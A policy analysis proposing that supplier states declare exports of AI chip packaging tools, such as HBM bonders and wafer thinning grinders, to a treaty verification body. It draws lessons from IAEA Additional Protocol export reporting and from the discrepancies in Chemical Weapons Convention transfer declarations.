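# Export declarations for AI chip packaging tools, modelled on the IAEA Additional Protocol

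## Why an AI treaty might track chip packaging tools

Export declarations for AI chip packaging tools could be used to check whether states comply with an international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). States whose companies sell the machines that thin, stack and join the parts of an AI chip would report each sale abroad to an international verification body. The body would compare those reports with what the buying states had declared about their own factories. The idea comes from nuclear safeguards. Under the Additional Protocol, which supplements a state's basic agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), governments already report exports of certain nuclear equipment. No AI treaty of this kind exists, but researchers have proposed several, most of which depend on controlling computer chips.

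### The problem of hidden production

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says chips suit verification because training a leading AI system takes large numbers of them, inspectors can count them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work of such a treaty into monitoring the data centres that states declare, finding the chips they hide, and making sure that new chips go to monitored sites. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellites can mostly identify a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), because its cooling plant is unusual for a building of that size. But a site with the power of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no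 distinctive exterior. A treaty body therefore does better to register chips at the factory than to look for them afterwards. If it registers every new chip, it has to search only once, when the treaty starts.

That holds only if the body knows every factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly run a fab (a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers) for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. They expect this to stay true for some years, but worry that dangerous AI may later need less computing power, so that smaller fabs would be enough. They say tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips would help then.

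A nearer-term reason to track packaging tools is that a state might be able to cheat without hiding a fab. It could open its fabs to inspectors, divert a small share of the wafers, and finish them in an undeclared building. The diverted silicon is of little use for frontier AI until someone thins the memory, stacks it and joins it to a processor, and most states would have to import the machines for that. This work is hard even for companies that do it openly. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026) describes packaging as a growing constraint on the memory that AI chips use. This route to cheating is hypothesized rather than documented, and good accounting of wafers at the fab might close it without tracking packaging tools.

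### From finished wafer to AI chip

An AI accelerator is a package that contains a processor and, next to it, stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Under the HBM4 standard, which the industry body JEDEC released in April 2025, a stack has 4 to 16 chips, holds up to 64 gigabytes and can exchange up to 2 terabytes of data a second with the processor, according to Eitan's *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM.

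A tower of 16 memory chips starts as wafers about 775 micrometres thick. The manufacturer has already formed the circuits and sunk copper-filled shafts, called through-silicon vias, part of the way down. The vias can carry signals up and down the tower only after the silicon beneath them is removed. To do this, technicians fix the wafer face down to a carrier, and a thinning tool grinds and polishes the back until the copper shows. The Singapore toolmaker ASMPT, where Eitan is chief scientific officer, has bonded a 16-chip sample with a maximum height of 775 micrometres, the thickness of one untouched wafer. Each layer therefore gets less than 50 micrometres, including the joint, so the thinning tool has to remove more than nine-tenths of the wafer. The best-known makers of these grinders, Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu, are Japanese. Silicon this thin tends to warp, and Applied Materials' *Tackling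 Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* describes the American company's equipment for depositing films that counteract the bending.

After the manufacturer has added solder bumps and cut the wafer into chips, a thermocompression bonder stacks the chips. It picks up a chip, lines up the bumps with the chip below, then presses and heats the pair until the solder joins them. ASMPT's machine can press with up to 300 newtons at up to 400 °C, and the company intends to cut the machine's placement error for HBM4 from under 2 micrometres to under 0.8.

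Factories have two main ways to join the chips in a stack. In the first, each chip carries a film that fills the gap beneath it while a thermocompression bonder forms the joints, one chip at a time. This works well with thin, warping chips, but it is slow and costly. In the second, the factory melts all the bumps in the stack at once and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound. This is more efficient and carries heat away better, but gives less control over warping. SK hynix uses the second method and still buys thermocompression bonders to place and tack the chips before the melt, so switching methods does not remove a factory's need for these machines.

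Few companies sell these bonders. Hanmi Semiconductor of South Korea took 71.2% of world revenue from HBM bonders in the first three quarters of 2025, according to figures from the research firm TechInsights that Hanmi publicised and Asia Business Daily reported. SEMES, also South Korean, had 13.1%, while Yamaha Robotics of Japan and ASMPT had 5.6% each. Suppliers' shares can be quite different inside one factory. In December 2025 roughly half of the about fifty bonders SK hynix was using for HBM4 came from ASMPT, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025), which relays unnamed sources of the Korean outlet The Elec. Another South Korean maker, Hanwha Semitech, had no bonders in use there at the time. Its thermocompression tools had returned it to profit by the second quarter of 2026, according to Fan's *Hanwha Semitech expands packaging tools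 as TCB turns profitable* (2026).

The hybrid bonder, a newer machine, may displace the thermocompression bonder. It joins copper and insulator surfaces directly, without solder, so the layers sit closer together and conduct heat better. Besi of the Netherlands and ASMPT are among the leaders in this market, and LG Electronics plans to mass-produce its own hybrid bonder by 2028, according to TrendForce. *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race* (Yu, 2026) notes that SK hynix has been evaluating a Hanwha machine on a production line. *HBM hybrid bonding race heats up, but memory makers slow to adopt* (Chiang) suggests that the shift has taken longer than the toolmakers hoped.

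Finally, a packaging plant sets the finished towers and the processor side by side on an interposer, a thin, densely wired slab, and mounts the assembly on a base that connects to the circuit board. The industry calls this 2.5D packaging, and TSMC dominates it for frontier AI chips. This step also needs bonders. Hanmi, whose main business is in HBM, launched a bonder for AI processors in June 2026, aimed at packaging contractors and foundries (fabs that make chips to other firms' designs) (Wang, 2026, *Hanmi targets advanced packaging market with FC Bonder 3.5*). By October, Hanmi was showing five 2.5D systems (Chiang, 2026, *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch*).

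### What an exported tool can reveal

So few HBM bonders are sold that each one could be tracked. If Hanmi's revenue of $247.7 million was 71.2% of the total, the world spent about $350 million on these bonders in nine months. That would buy roughly 130 machines at the price TrendForce gives for a recent ASMPT model, about 4 billion won, or $2.7 million. This estimate is rough. It would be higher if some of the bonders were cheaper models, and the market has probably grown since: TrendForce expected SK hynix alone to order about 100 bonders in March 2026. But tracking even several hundred machines a year would be far easier than tracking AI chips, of which Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million worldwide.

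Suppose a state has declared no HBM plant, but South Korea and Singapore report exporting a total of eight thermocompression bonders to it in a year. SK hynix was using about fifty for its HBM4 production in late 2025, so eight could support a modest line. The verification body would have reason to ask where the machines are and what they are used for. Market analysts already make this kind of inference. In April 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed a Korean press report that bonder orders were rising as China scaled up production of HBM2, an older generation of the memory. Other reports had already pointed to that production, so the orders were only supporting evidence.

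Public information is often insufficient for such an inference. When Hanmi began supplying packaging bonders to a Taiwanese foundry in 2026, the buyer's name and the contract's size stayed confidential. According to *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보* (이, 2026), the volume was probably just under the level at which Korean rules require disclosure. The exporter knows the details and its government can find them out, but a treaty body would have to rely on that government to pass them on.

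Even when a declaration gives full details, the arrival of a bonder is weak evidence of AI chip packaging. Eitan recommends ASMPT's thermocompression machine for ordinary processors and graphics chips as well as for stacked memory. Hanwha Semitech's profile at the industry association SEMI lists wire bonders, flip-chip bonders and die bonders beside its thermocompression model, so a sale by an HBM toolmaker may have nothing to do with HBM. Thinning tools are even more ambiguous, because manufacturers thin wafers for many ordinary chips. A bonder can also sit in storage as a spare or move to another building after delivery, and it can't produce anything without a supply of memory wafers and processors.

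A lack of export reports is also weak evidence that no one is buying packaging tools. SK hynix ordered 44.2 billion won worth of HBM4 bonders from Hanmi in June 2026 (김, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 한미반도체에 TC본더 442억원 발주…HBM4 생산 확대 신호탄*). Both companies are South Korean, so an export report would show the machines only if they left the country. The same would be true if a Chinese factory bought Chinese bonders.

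### What existing proposals provide

The fullest treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) expressly includes advanced-packaging equipment in its definition of "AI chip manufacturing equipment" and leaves the complete list to an annex. Under Article VI of the draft, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of AI chip production, from the fabrication of HBM and processors through testing, packaging and assembly, and production would stop where monitoring is not feasible.

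The same article forbids any party to sell or transfer AI chips, or the equipment for making them, unless the technical body authorises and tracks the transfer. The draft presumes approval for chips that stay among treaty parties, but each transfer of equipment needs a consensus of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, after an assessment of the risk that the receiving state will divert the equipment or leave the treaty. The draft presumes denial for transfers to non-parties. Scher and colleagues say equipment is treated more strictly than chips because chips usually serve for a few years, whereas the capacity to make them lasts much longer, and a state might join, build up an industry and then withdraw. Read literally, the text would require the United States and China to agree before ASMPT could ship a bonder from Singapore to an SK hynix plant in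 South Korea.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a range of possible measures rather than propose a treaty. One is a chain of custody, in which firms document the transfer and storage of components along the chip supply chain. In another, intelligence agencies and an international body track major inputs, from raw materials to the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. They rate this as moderately feasible within one to three years and leave the details to future work. They also suggest shared export controls, under which members keep a common list of restricted destinations for AI chips and major components, so that an exporter in effect needs a licence from an international authority. They doubt that such an arrangement would survive if a member decided to break it.

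Other proposals cover similar measures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of the agreement would not export large quantities of advanced chips to states that fail to meet international safeguards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses restricting access to chipmaking equipment and gives lithography machines, photomasks and silicon wafers as examples. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six included some form of chip production tracking and two included export controls on fab equipment. Their comparison has no category for states reporting tool exports.

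No published proposal appears to call specifically for export declarations on packaging tools. Existing proposals include licensing for chipmaking equipment, which covers packaging tools in one draft, and general ideas about record-keeping along the supply chain. A system in which supplier states declare their exports of bonders and thinning tools would combine those ideas with nuclear practice, but it is hypothetical and no state has tried it.

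### Declaring an export and controlling it

An export control is a national rule that forbids an export or requires the seller to obtain a licence first. An export declaration is a state's report to an international body that a listed item has left its territory, and the body cannot refuse the export. Article VI of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft combines the two, since the technical body both authorises and tracks transfers. A system based only on declarations would track transfers without authorising them.

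American exporters already handle export declarations and licences as separate paperwork. Before a shipment leaves, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the details electronically with the government and receives a number as proof of filing (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Some goods also need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs US controls on items with both civilian and military uses. An auditor can check that the parties, quantities and destinations in the two records agree. US agencies can consult the filings, but the government withholds them from the public for commercial and national-security reasons. An international declaration would require the government to give some of the same information to an outside body.

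An export control would let the South Korean and Singaporean governments stop the shipments of the eight bonders, whereas a declaration requirement would only inform the verification body about them. Declarations would therefore require less of supplier states, which could keep their own licensing policies and would not have to agree on who should get the tools. They would also provide information about trade between friendly states, where licensing is often light or absent.

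A declaration prevents nothing by itself. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents as low in effectiveness, because companies can forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures. Reports from two governments about the same machine would be harder to falsify than one company's file, unless the governments colluded. But even honest reporting would do little about the case that worries Scher and colleagues, in which a state joins the treaty, imports its tools openly, declares all of them and then leaves.

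## How states report nuclear-related exports to the IAEA

States report exports of nuclear equipment to the IAEA because inspectors found a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors had been visiting declared facilities at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre, while Iraq worked on a bomb in other buildings on the same site and at larger plants elsewhere.

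### From Iraq's imports to a binding duty

Iraq bought much of the equipment for this work abroad. As Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues recount in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), it imported designs and equipment for a plant that converted uranium into compounds suitable for enrichment, high-voltage power supplies for machines that separated uranium electromagnetically, and assemblies and parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it. No exporting state had to report these sales to the IAEA, and none did, because safeguards agreements dealt with nuclear material and the equipment contained none.

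The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union began reporting their exports of nuclear material to the IAEA in 1974, according to Goodman and Stern in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*. For specialised equipment, the NPT required an exporter to make sure that safeguards would apply at the destination, but the exporter did this by getting an assurance from the buyer's government, without contacting the IAEA.

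In the year before the war, some governments were tracking and intercepting secret purchases for Iraq's centrifuge programme, but they did not tell the IAEA all they knew and gave it no evidence of specific sites. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that these governments may not have known where in Iraq the goods were going, in which case inspectors could have done little with the information. Under the reporting rule that states later agreed on, reports include the place where the buyer will use the equipment.

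In February 1992, the IAEA's secretariat, its permanent staff, proposed a reporting system to the Board of Governors, the body of 35 member states that sets policy. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements (the type the NPT requires, covering all of a state's nuclear material) would report their exports and imports of sensitive equipment. Other states would report their trade in this equipment with those states, and the IAEA would verify the reports. In June, the secretariat proposed a version that still covered exports and imports but left out verification.

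The Board was not ready to make even that compulsory, but many of its members were willing to report voluntarily, and in February 1993 it endorsed a Voluntary Reporting Scheme. By then the requirement to report equipment imports had also been dropped. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022) describes a scheme that covered imports and exports of nuclear material but only exports of equipment. For its list of equipment, the Board used the Trigger List of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose member states agree on common guidelines for nuclear exports. According to Goodman and Stern, it did so "as a practical measure and for reasons of convenience only".

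Reporting became binding through the Model Additional Protocol, which a committee of member states negotiated from July 1996 to April 1997 and the Board approved on 15 May 1997. States without nuclear weapons but with large nuclear industries worried about the cost of the new measures and the intrusion on their companies. According to the researcher Oliver Meier, whom Rosenthal and colleagues cite, Germany stalled at first and changed its position only after President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl. States that make chip packaging tools would probably have similar worries.

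The negotiators argued at length over Annex I, a new list of manufacturing activities that states would have to declare. They accepted Annex II, the list of reportable exports, with little debate because it came from the voluntary scheme. This suggests that an AI treaty could be easier to negotiate if a few supplier states first tested a list by voluntarily reporting their exports of packaging tools. But the negotiators also kept the voluntary scheme's limits. The protocol has no systematic verification of export reports and no routine reporting of equipment imports. It also leaves out dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, although Iraq had bought those too.

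The voluntary scheme still exists, but states hardly use it. Goodman and Stern found in the IAEA's safeguards report for 2022 that 35 states and the European Union had committed to take part, but few states had submitted reports. They conclude that compulsory reporting has taken its place, so the small number of reports isn't evidence that voluntary reporting was bound to fail. But in 1997, before compulsory reporting had spread, Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, complained that the scheme was voluntary and that not all states took part.

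### What the article requires

The 1997 Model Additional Protocol is a template, and each state that accepts it concludes its own Additional Protocol with the IAEA. Under part (a) of Article 2.a.(ix), the state must report each export of an item listed in Annex II, giving the item's identity, the quantity, the location of intended use in the receiving state, and the date or expected date of export.

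The protocol doesn't define what an item's identity includes. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), a state gives the item's paragraph number in Annex II and any details that help to identify it, such as its dimensions, capacity, serial number and the manufacturer's name and address. For the location, the state gives the name and address of the organisation that will use the item, based on what it knows when it reports. If the buyer later moves the item to another building in the same country, Article 2.a.(ix) doesn't require anyone to report the move.

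Under part (b), a state has to confirm a shipment it imported only when the IAEA specifically asks. The original wording was muddled because it had the importer confirm information provided "in accordance with paragraph (a) above", and paragraph (a) of a state's protocol deals with that state's own exports. In October 1998, a correction to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998) changed the phrase to refer to information from another state about exports to the importer. The corrected text doesn't say that the other state must have an Additional Protocol, so the IAEA could presumably ask about a shipment it had learned of through the voluntary scheme.

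When the IAEA makes such a request, it tells the importing government which state reported the export, what the item was, how many there were and where the buyer was supposed to use them. The importing government confirms these details and adds the date of arrival, or replies that the item has not arrived. This makes the reply easy to prepare, but a government that wanted to conceal something could repeat the details it received. An AI treaty could make this harder by having importers report every listed tool before they see the exporter's declaration. So few thermocompression bonders are sold that this would add little paperwork.

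Annex II has seven categories:

1. reactors and their major equipment
2. non-nuclear materials for reactors, such as very pure graphite
3. plants for reprocessing used fuel
4. plants for making fuel
5. plants for enriching uranium
6. plants for producing heavy water and other forms of deuterium
7. plants for converting uranium from one chemical form to another

For the five types of plant, the list covers equipment as well as whole facilities. The first category includes the reactor pressure vessel, the metal container that holds a reactor's core. Many industries use metal pressure vessels, but an exporter has to report only those "especially designed or prepared" for a reactor. According to Mayhew, this phrase limits the list to items with a nuclear use, although the negotiators deliberately left the Board free to add other kinds of items. The Board has not changed the list since 1997.

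A reported export of a pressure vessel is therefore much stronger evidence of a reactor project than a reported export of a bonder would be of AI chip production.

### From the company's form to the IAEA

Governments rarely make or ship this equipment themselves, so each needs a way to collect the information from companies. The United States signed its Additional Protocol in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009 (Kovacic, Cain et al., 2017, *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol*). The US protocol uses the model text but adds a right to withhold information of national security significance.

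Suppose an American nuclear company ships control rods to a foreign reactor. If the IAEA has selected the company's site for safeguards, the company follows the US government's *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities* (2011) and fills in three forms. AP-M describes the export, AP-B gives contact details, and AP-A contains a responsible official's certification that the report is true and complete to the best of their knowledge. Other American companies use a parallel set of forms.

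Companies send their forms to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which keeps the national database and compiles the US declaration from them. Companies have 15 days from the end of the quarter to report, and the government has 60 days from the same date to send its declaration to the IAEA. This leaves officials about six weeks to check the entries.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date for goods shipped on 1 January |
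|---|---|---|
| Company reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security | 15 days after the quarter ends | 15 April |
| US government sends its declaration to the IAEA | 60 days after the quarter ends | 30 May |
| IAEA asks the importing state for confirmation | None | 30 May, if it asks the same day |
| Importing state replies | 60 days after the request | 29 July |

The IAEA may therefore wait 149 days for the first report of the control rods and 209 days for the importer's reply, even if it asks the importer at once. The first wait can reach 151 days in the third and fourth quarters, which are slightly longer. Goods that leave on the last day of a quarter must be declared within 60 days. If exports are spread evenly over the year and governments always use the full time, the average wait for the first report is about 105 days.

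A five-month delay might not matter much for a memory factory that will run for years. It would matter more if a state imported bonders shortly before leaving an AI treaty, because the machines could be in use before the verification body learned of them. A treaty could set shorter deadlines, since American exporters' electronic filings already give the US government much of the information before a shipment leaves.

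The IAEA guidelines include specimen declarations from an imaginary country called Ruritania. In one, dated 11 August 2001, Ruritania reports that it exported three copper vapour lasers on 15 May. It gives the Annex II paragraph, the manufacturer, three serial numbers, and the name and street address of the company that will use the lasers. Each entry has a number, which forms a unique reference when combined with the declaration number and the name of the state.

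In another sample reply, the IAEA has asked Ruritania about 24 control rods it imported from a second imaginary country. Ruritania confirms that the rods reached a named reactor on 1 November 2001, lists the numbers on them, and cites the exporting state's entry. The IAEA wants these replies to be specific enough to support a request for complementary access, which is its right to visit certain locations.

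A state that exported nothing on the list during a quarter must still send a declaration with the words "Nothing to declare". The U.S. Department of Energy calls this a null declaration. It lets the IAEA distinguish a state with no exports from one that forgot to report, and if a shipment is discovered later, the state's false denial is already on record.

The guidelines are not legally binding. They advise states to include serial numbers and street addresses as a way to meet the protocol's broader requirements. Nearly all the states that had submitted declarations before 2004 followed the guidelines. The IAEA also provides free software, Protocol Reporter, for preparing declarations. According to Kovacic and colleagues, the version it released in 2016 lets companies draft their own entries, which the national authority then reviews and combines.

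A government can report only the exports it knows about. Kovacic and colleagues, who work at US national laboratories that help other countries prepare their declarations, say that finding everyone with something to declare is one of the most daunting parts of the job. A national authority may know its reactor operators well but be unaware of a private company that makes components for a nuclear facility. Kovacic and colleagues advise officials to search company websites, trade publications and local news, then use a questionnaire to help decide whether an activity is reportable. Officials should also record why they decided something was not reportable, in case the IAEA asks.

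Identifying exporters should be easier for packaging tools than for nuclear goods, at least for new machines from established companies. South Korean officials, for example, would not have to search for the toolmaker Hanmi. But a government would still have to know about each shipment. Blix noted in 1997 that the Additional Protocol would likewise oblige states to have some form of export control, if only to know what was entering and leaving the country.

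Reporting costs companies little. The US government estimated that about 129 respondents would spend a total of 844 hours a year, at a cost of $43,205, on all Additional Protocol forms, including those on research, manufacturing and uranium. That is about six and a half hours and $335 each. The estimate leaves out the government's own costs and any commercial harm from disclosing who bought what. To limit such harm, Article 15 of the protocol requires the IAEA to protect the confidential information it receives. Toolmakers would want at least as much protection, since who buys a bonder can be a trade secret.

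### Which states have agreed to report

No state has to conclude an Additional Protocol. A draft final document from an NPT review conference, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, describes concluding one as "the sovereign decision of any State" but says the protocol is a legal obligation once it is in force.

The number of states with a protocol in force has grown steadily but slowly. Ninety NPT parties had one in March 2009, twelve years after the Board approved the model, and 129 states in all had one by May 2017. By 30 June 2025 the total had reached 144, according to the IAEA, and 138 of those states also had comprehensive safeguards agreements. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026), a statement to the Board in June 2026, puts the number of states with both at 140, after Somalia and Guinea joined. If the six states that had a protocol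 without a comprehensive agreement in 2025 still have one, the total is now 146.

Duties vary between these protocols. States without nuclear weapons are expected to adopt the full model, but the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states could choose which parts to accept. The United States accepted all the measures, subject to its national security exclusion, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their links with states without nuclear weapons. The protocol published by the UK government (2018) similarly requires declarations of Annex I manufacturing only when the work is linked to those states.

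Such exemptions fit the NPT, which allows these five states to keep their weapons and uses safeguards mainly to check on other states. An AI treaty that restricted the United States and China would need full reports about both. The nuclear precedent gives little reason to expect that they would agree to this, since neither accepted the model protocol without reservations.

Saudi Arabia, for example, has not taken on the Additional Protocol's duty to report nuclear-related exports. The nuclear cooperation agreement it signed with the United States in July 2026 does not require it to sign an Additional Protocol, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the measures Saudi Arabia was preparing came close to an Additional Protocol.

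If an American company sold Saudi Arabia a reactor pressure vessel, the United States would still have to report the export, because the duty depends on the exporter's protocol. The IAEA could not use part (b) to make the Saudi government confirm that the vessel had arrived. A supplier country without a protocol would have no duty to report the sale, whichever country bought the vessel. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement could require reports on bonders going to countries outside the treaty, provided that South Korea, Singapore, Japan and the other exporting countries had joined.

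## How export reports are checked, and how well this has worked

The IAEA can learn from an export report even when the importing state has no duty to confirm it. If the United States reported selling a reactor pressure vessel to Saudi Arabia, IAEA analysts would know when the vessel left and which Saudi organisation expected to use it. Goodman and Stern say such reports give the IAEA otherwise unavailable insight into states without an Additional Protocol. The reports also help with countries that have very little nuclear material, because a "small quantities protocol" excuses those countries from most safeguards procedures and the IAEA has little other data on them. When a state brings an Additional Protocol into force, analysts can compare its first declaration with the sales to it that other governments have already reported.

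### What IAEA analysts do with a report

The most basic check is to compare the exporter's report with the importer's. For equipment, the IAEA often has only the exporter's report, because importers confirm a shipment only when the IAEA asks. For nuclear material, it should have both. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements report the material that enters and leaves their territory, and the five nuclear-weapon states report their trade with those states. (France promised to do so in 1984 and China in 1991, and all five later made the commitment binding.) If Britain reports sending uranium to Japan but Japan doesn't report receiving it, Japan's account of its nuclear material may be incomplete.

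The IAEA calls this comparison transit matching. Goodman and Stern write that transit matching and the cross-checking of equipment reports have helped analysts detect anomalies and start investigations, but they don't say how many.

Analysts also compare export reports with open trade data. If the data show that a country exported nuclear equipment but its government reported nothing, the IAEA can ask the government to explain. The comparison tests the exporter's honesty and competence as well as the importer's. It probably also produces false leads, since customs categories are usually much broader than the entries in Annex II.

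Third, the IAEA can use the reports to build a timeline. Suppose a government says it stopped working on reactor fuel in 2015, but a supplier state reports shipping it equipment for a fuel plant in 2018. Either the government's account is wrong or the shipment has some other explanation. Goodman and Stern say timelines based on declared exports and other procurement data have occasionally allowed the IAEA to work out when an activity started or stopped. In some cases, the timelines contradicted what the IAEA had heard from other sources.

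All of this goes into a state evaluation, in which analysts review the sources separately and then together, taking into account how reliable and detailed each one is. They check whether the state's purchases fit the nuclear programme it has declared. For example, a state that has declared one small research reactor has no obvious need for equipment to reprocess used fuel. Trade information also helps analysts to judge what a state's industry can do, and so which routes to a weapon they should worry about most. The IAEA uses that judgement to plan its inspections, so an export report can be useful even if it agrees with everything else the IAEA knows.

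*States' Reporting of Annex II Exports (AP) and the Significance for Safeguards* (Sevini, Idinger and colleagues, 2014), written by a team that included IAEA and European Commission staff, likewise treats the reports as one contribution to this consistency analysis. It adds that states could volunteer other information from their licensing of nuclear-related exports. They could, for example, report refused licences. Annex II requires no report when a government blocks a sale, because nothing leaves the country, but an attempt to buy the equipment may be as revealing as a purchase.

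### What is known about results in the nuclear case

No published account appears to name a state whose secret nuclear work was discovered through an Annex II report. Goodman worked at the US State Department and Stern at Brookhaven National Laboratory when they wrote their paper. It argues for updating the annexes, so they had good reason to cite such a case if they could. Their closest example is the contradictory timelines, and they identify neither the states nor the activities.

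This is weak evidence that the reports don't work. The IAEA has to keep what states tell it confidential, so if a government corrects its declaration after a private letter, the public may never find out. Some states may also have avoided buying equipment openly because they knew the supplier would report it. But the reports might equally be of little use in finding cheats, since the public record would look much the same either way. People who have worked with the system say it is useful, but outsiders can't calculate how often it catches anything or raises a false alarm.

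The evidence that the duty to report improves governments' knowledge of their own trade is somewhat better. *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (Rockwood, 2018) surveyed 20 states and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, which reported benefits including better controls on exports and imports. All 20 states had chosen to conclude an Additional Protocol and agreed to take part in the survey, so they may have been more favourable than most.

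### How often chemical exporters and importers disagree

Public figures from the Chemical Weapons Convention show what happens when both sides of a trade have to report it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance, has 193 member states. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have few uses outside weapons. Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals have more civilian uses, and industry makes many of the Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. Every year, each member state declares how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it exported to and imported from every other country.

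For most of the larger transfers, the two states' declarations don't match. OPCW (2025) counted 1,613 transfers of these chemicals between members in 2023, and 807 of them were above the quantity at which states must declare them. It found discrepancies in 567 of the 807, or 70%. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports almost the same rate for 2019 and says the rates in earlier years were consistent with it.

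| | Trade in 2019 | Trade in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared transfers between members | 1,603 | 1,613 |
| Transfers above the declaration threshold | 817 | 807 |
| Of these, transfers with a discrepancy | 581 | 567 |
| Share with a discrepancy | 71% | 70% |
| States involved in a discrepancy | 92 | 89 |

The OPCW records a discrepancy if one state declares a transfer above the threshold and the other declares nothing, or if both declare it and their figures differ by more than the threshold. The threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals is 30 tonnes, so two states' figures can differ by 29 tonnes without being recorded as a discrepancy. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the threshold ranges from 1 kilogram to 1 tonne.

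Drafting errors are among the most frequent causes of transfer discrepancies, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022). Officials enter litres where the form requires kilograms, or confuse kilograms with tonnes. Some countries use a comma to mark thousands and others use it as a decimal point, so one official can read "1,500" as 1,500 tonnes and another can read it as 1.5 tonnes.

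Officials also mix up chemicals. In one of the OPCW's examples, country A declares that it exported 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to country B, which declares that it imported only 20. The gap of 35 tonnes exceeds the threshold for a discrepancy. Country A then checks its records and finds that 20 of the 55 tonnes were a different Schedule 3 chemical. This reduces the gap to 15 tonnes, which the OPCW no longer treats as a discrepancy, although nobody has explained it.

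Two states' declarations can differ even when neither has made a mistake. If a cargo leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter declares it in one year and the importer in the next, which produces a discrepancy in both years. In another OPCW example, one state declares 58 tonnes of a mixture while the other declares its two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The totals agree, but the OPCW's system records three discrepancies.

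Customs procedures add further errors. An exporter may name a country that the cargo only passed through, or a government may not know what is moving through its free ports.

Different national rules are a larger problem. The OPCW's staff reviewed the discrepancies for 2015 and found that the most common causes were differences in how states had implemented decisions by the convention's members (OPCW, 2017). Some governments ask companies to report every transfer, while others ask only for the large ones. The United Kingdom, for example, has no minimum threshold for declaring Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals (UK government, *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, 2025), so a British declaration can include small sales that companies in the partner country did not have to report.

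Export and import declarations can differ even when both countries use the same threshold, if governments apply it to each company instead of to the national total. Several small exporters may each fall below the threshold while the importer that buys from all of them is above it. The OPCW gives an example in which country A declares exports of 1.2 tonnes of a chemical and country B declares imports of 2.6 tonnes.

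The OPCW's annual report doesn't show how many of the 567 discrepancies governments later explained, or whether any involved a diversion to weapons. Explanations can be hard to find, and the OPCW's form lets a government answer that it has checked its data and found no error. If one of the 567 hid a diversion, an official picking a discrepancy at random would have about a 0.2% chance of choosing it. Officials can improve those odds by starting with the most dangerous chemicals and the largest gaps, but they still have to clear up many clerical errors.

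The problem has also persisted. The rate for 2023 was only about one percentage point lower than for 2019, although the OPCW issued its guidance in 2022. The guidance might have helped governments resolve discrepancies without reducing the number that arise. In November 2024, officials from 128 member states met in The Hague and discussed, among other topics, the best ways to resolve discrepancies (OPCW 2025).

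Late declarations are another obstacle, since the OPCW can't compare two declarations until it has both. Of the 102 states that submitted annual declarations of past activities in 2024, 76 met the deadline. When a member exports to a state outside the convention, the OPCW has no importer's declaration to compare with the exporter's. Seven members declared such exports of Schedule 3 chemicals, to three states. The IAEA has a similar problem with equipment sold to a state that has no Additional Protocol.

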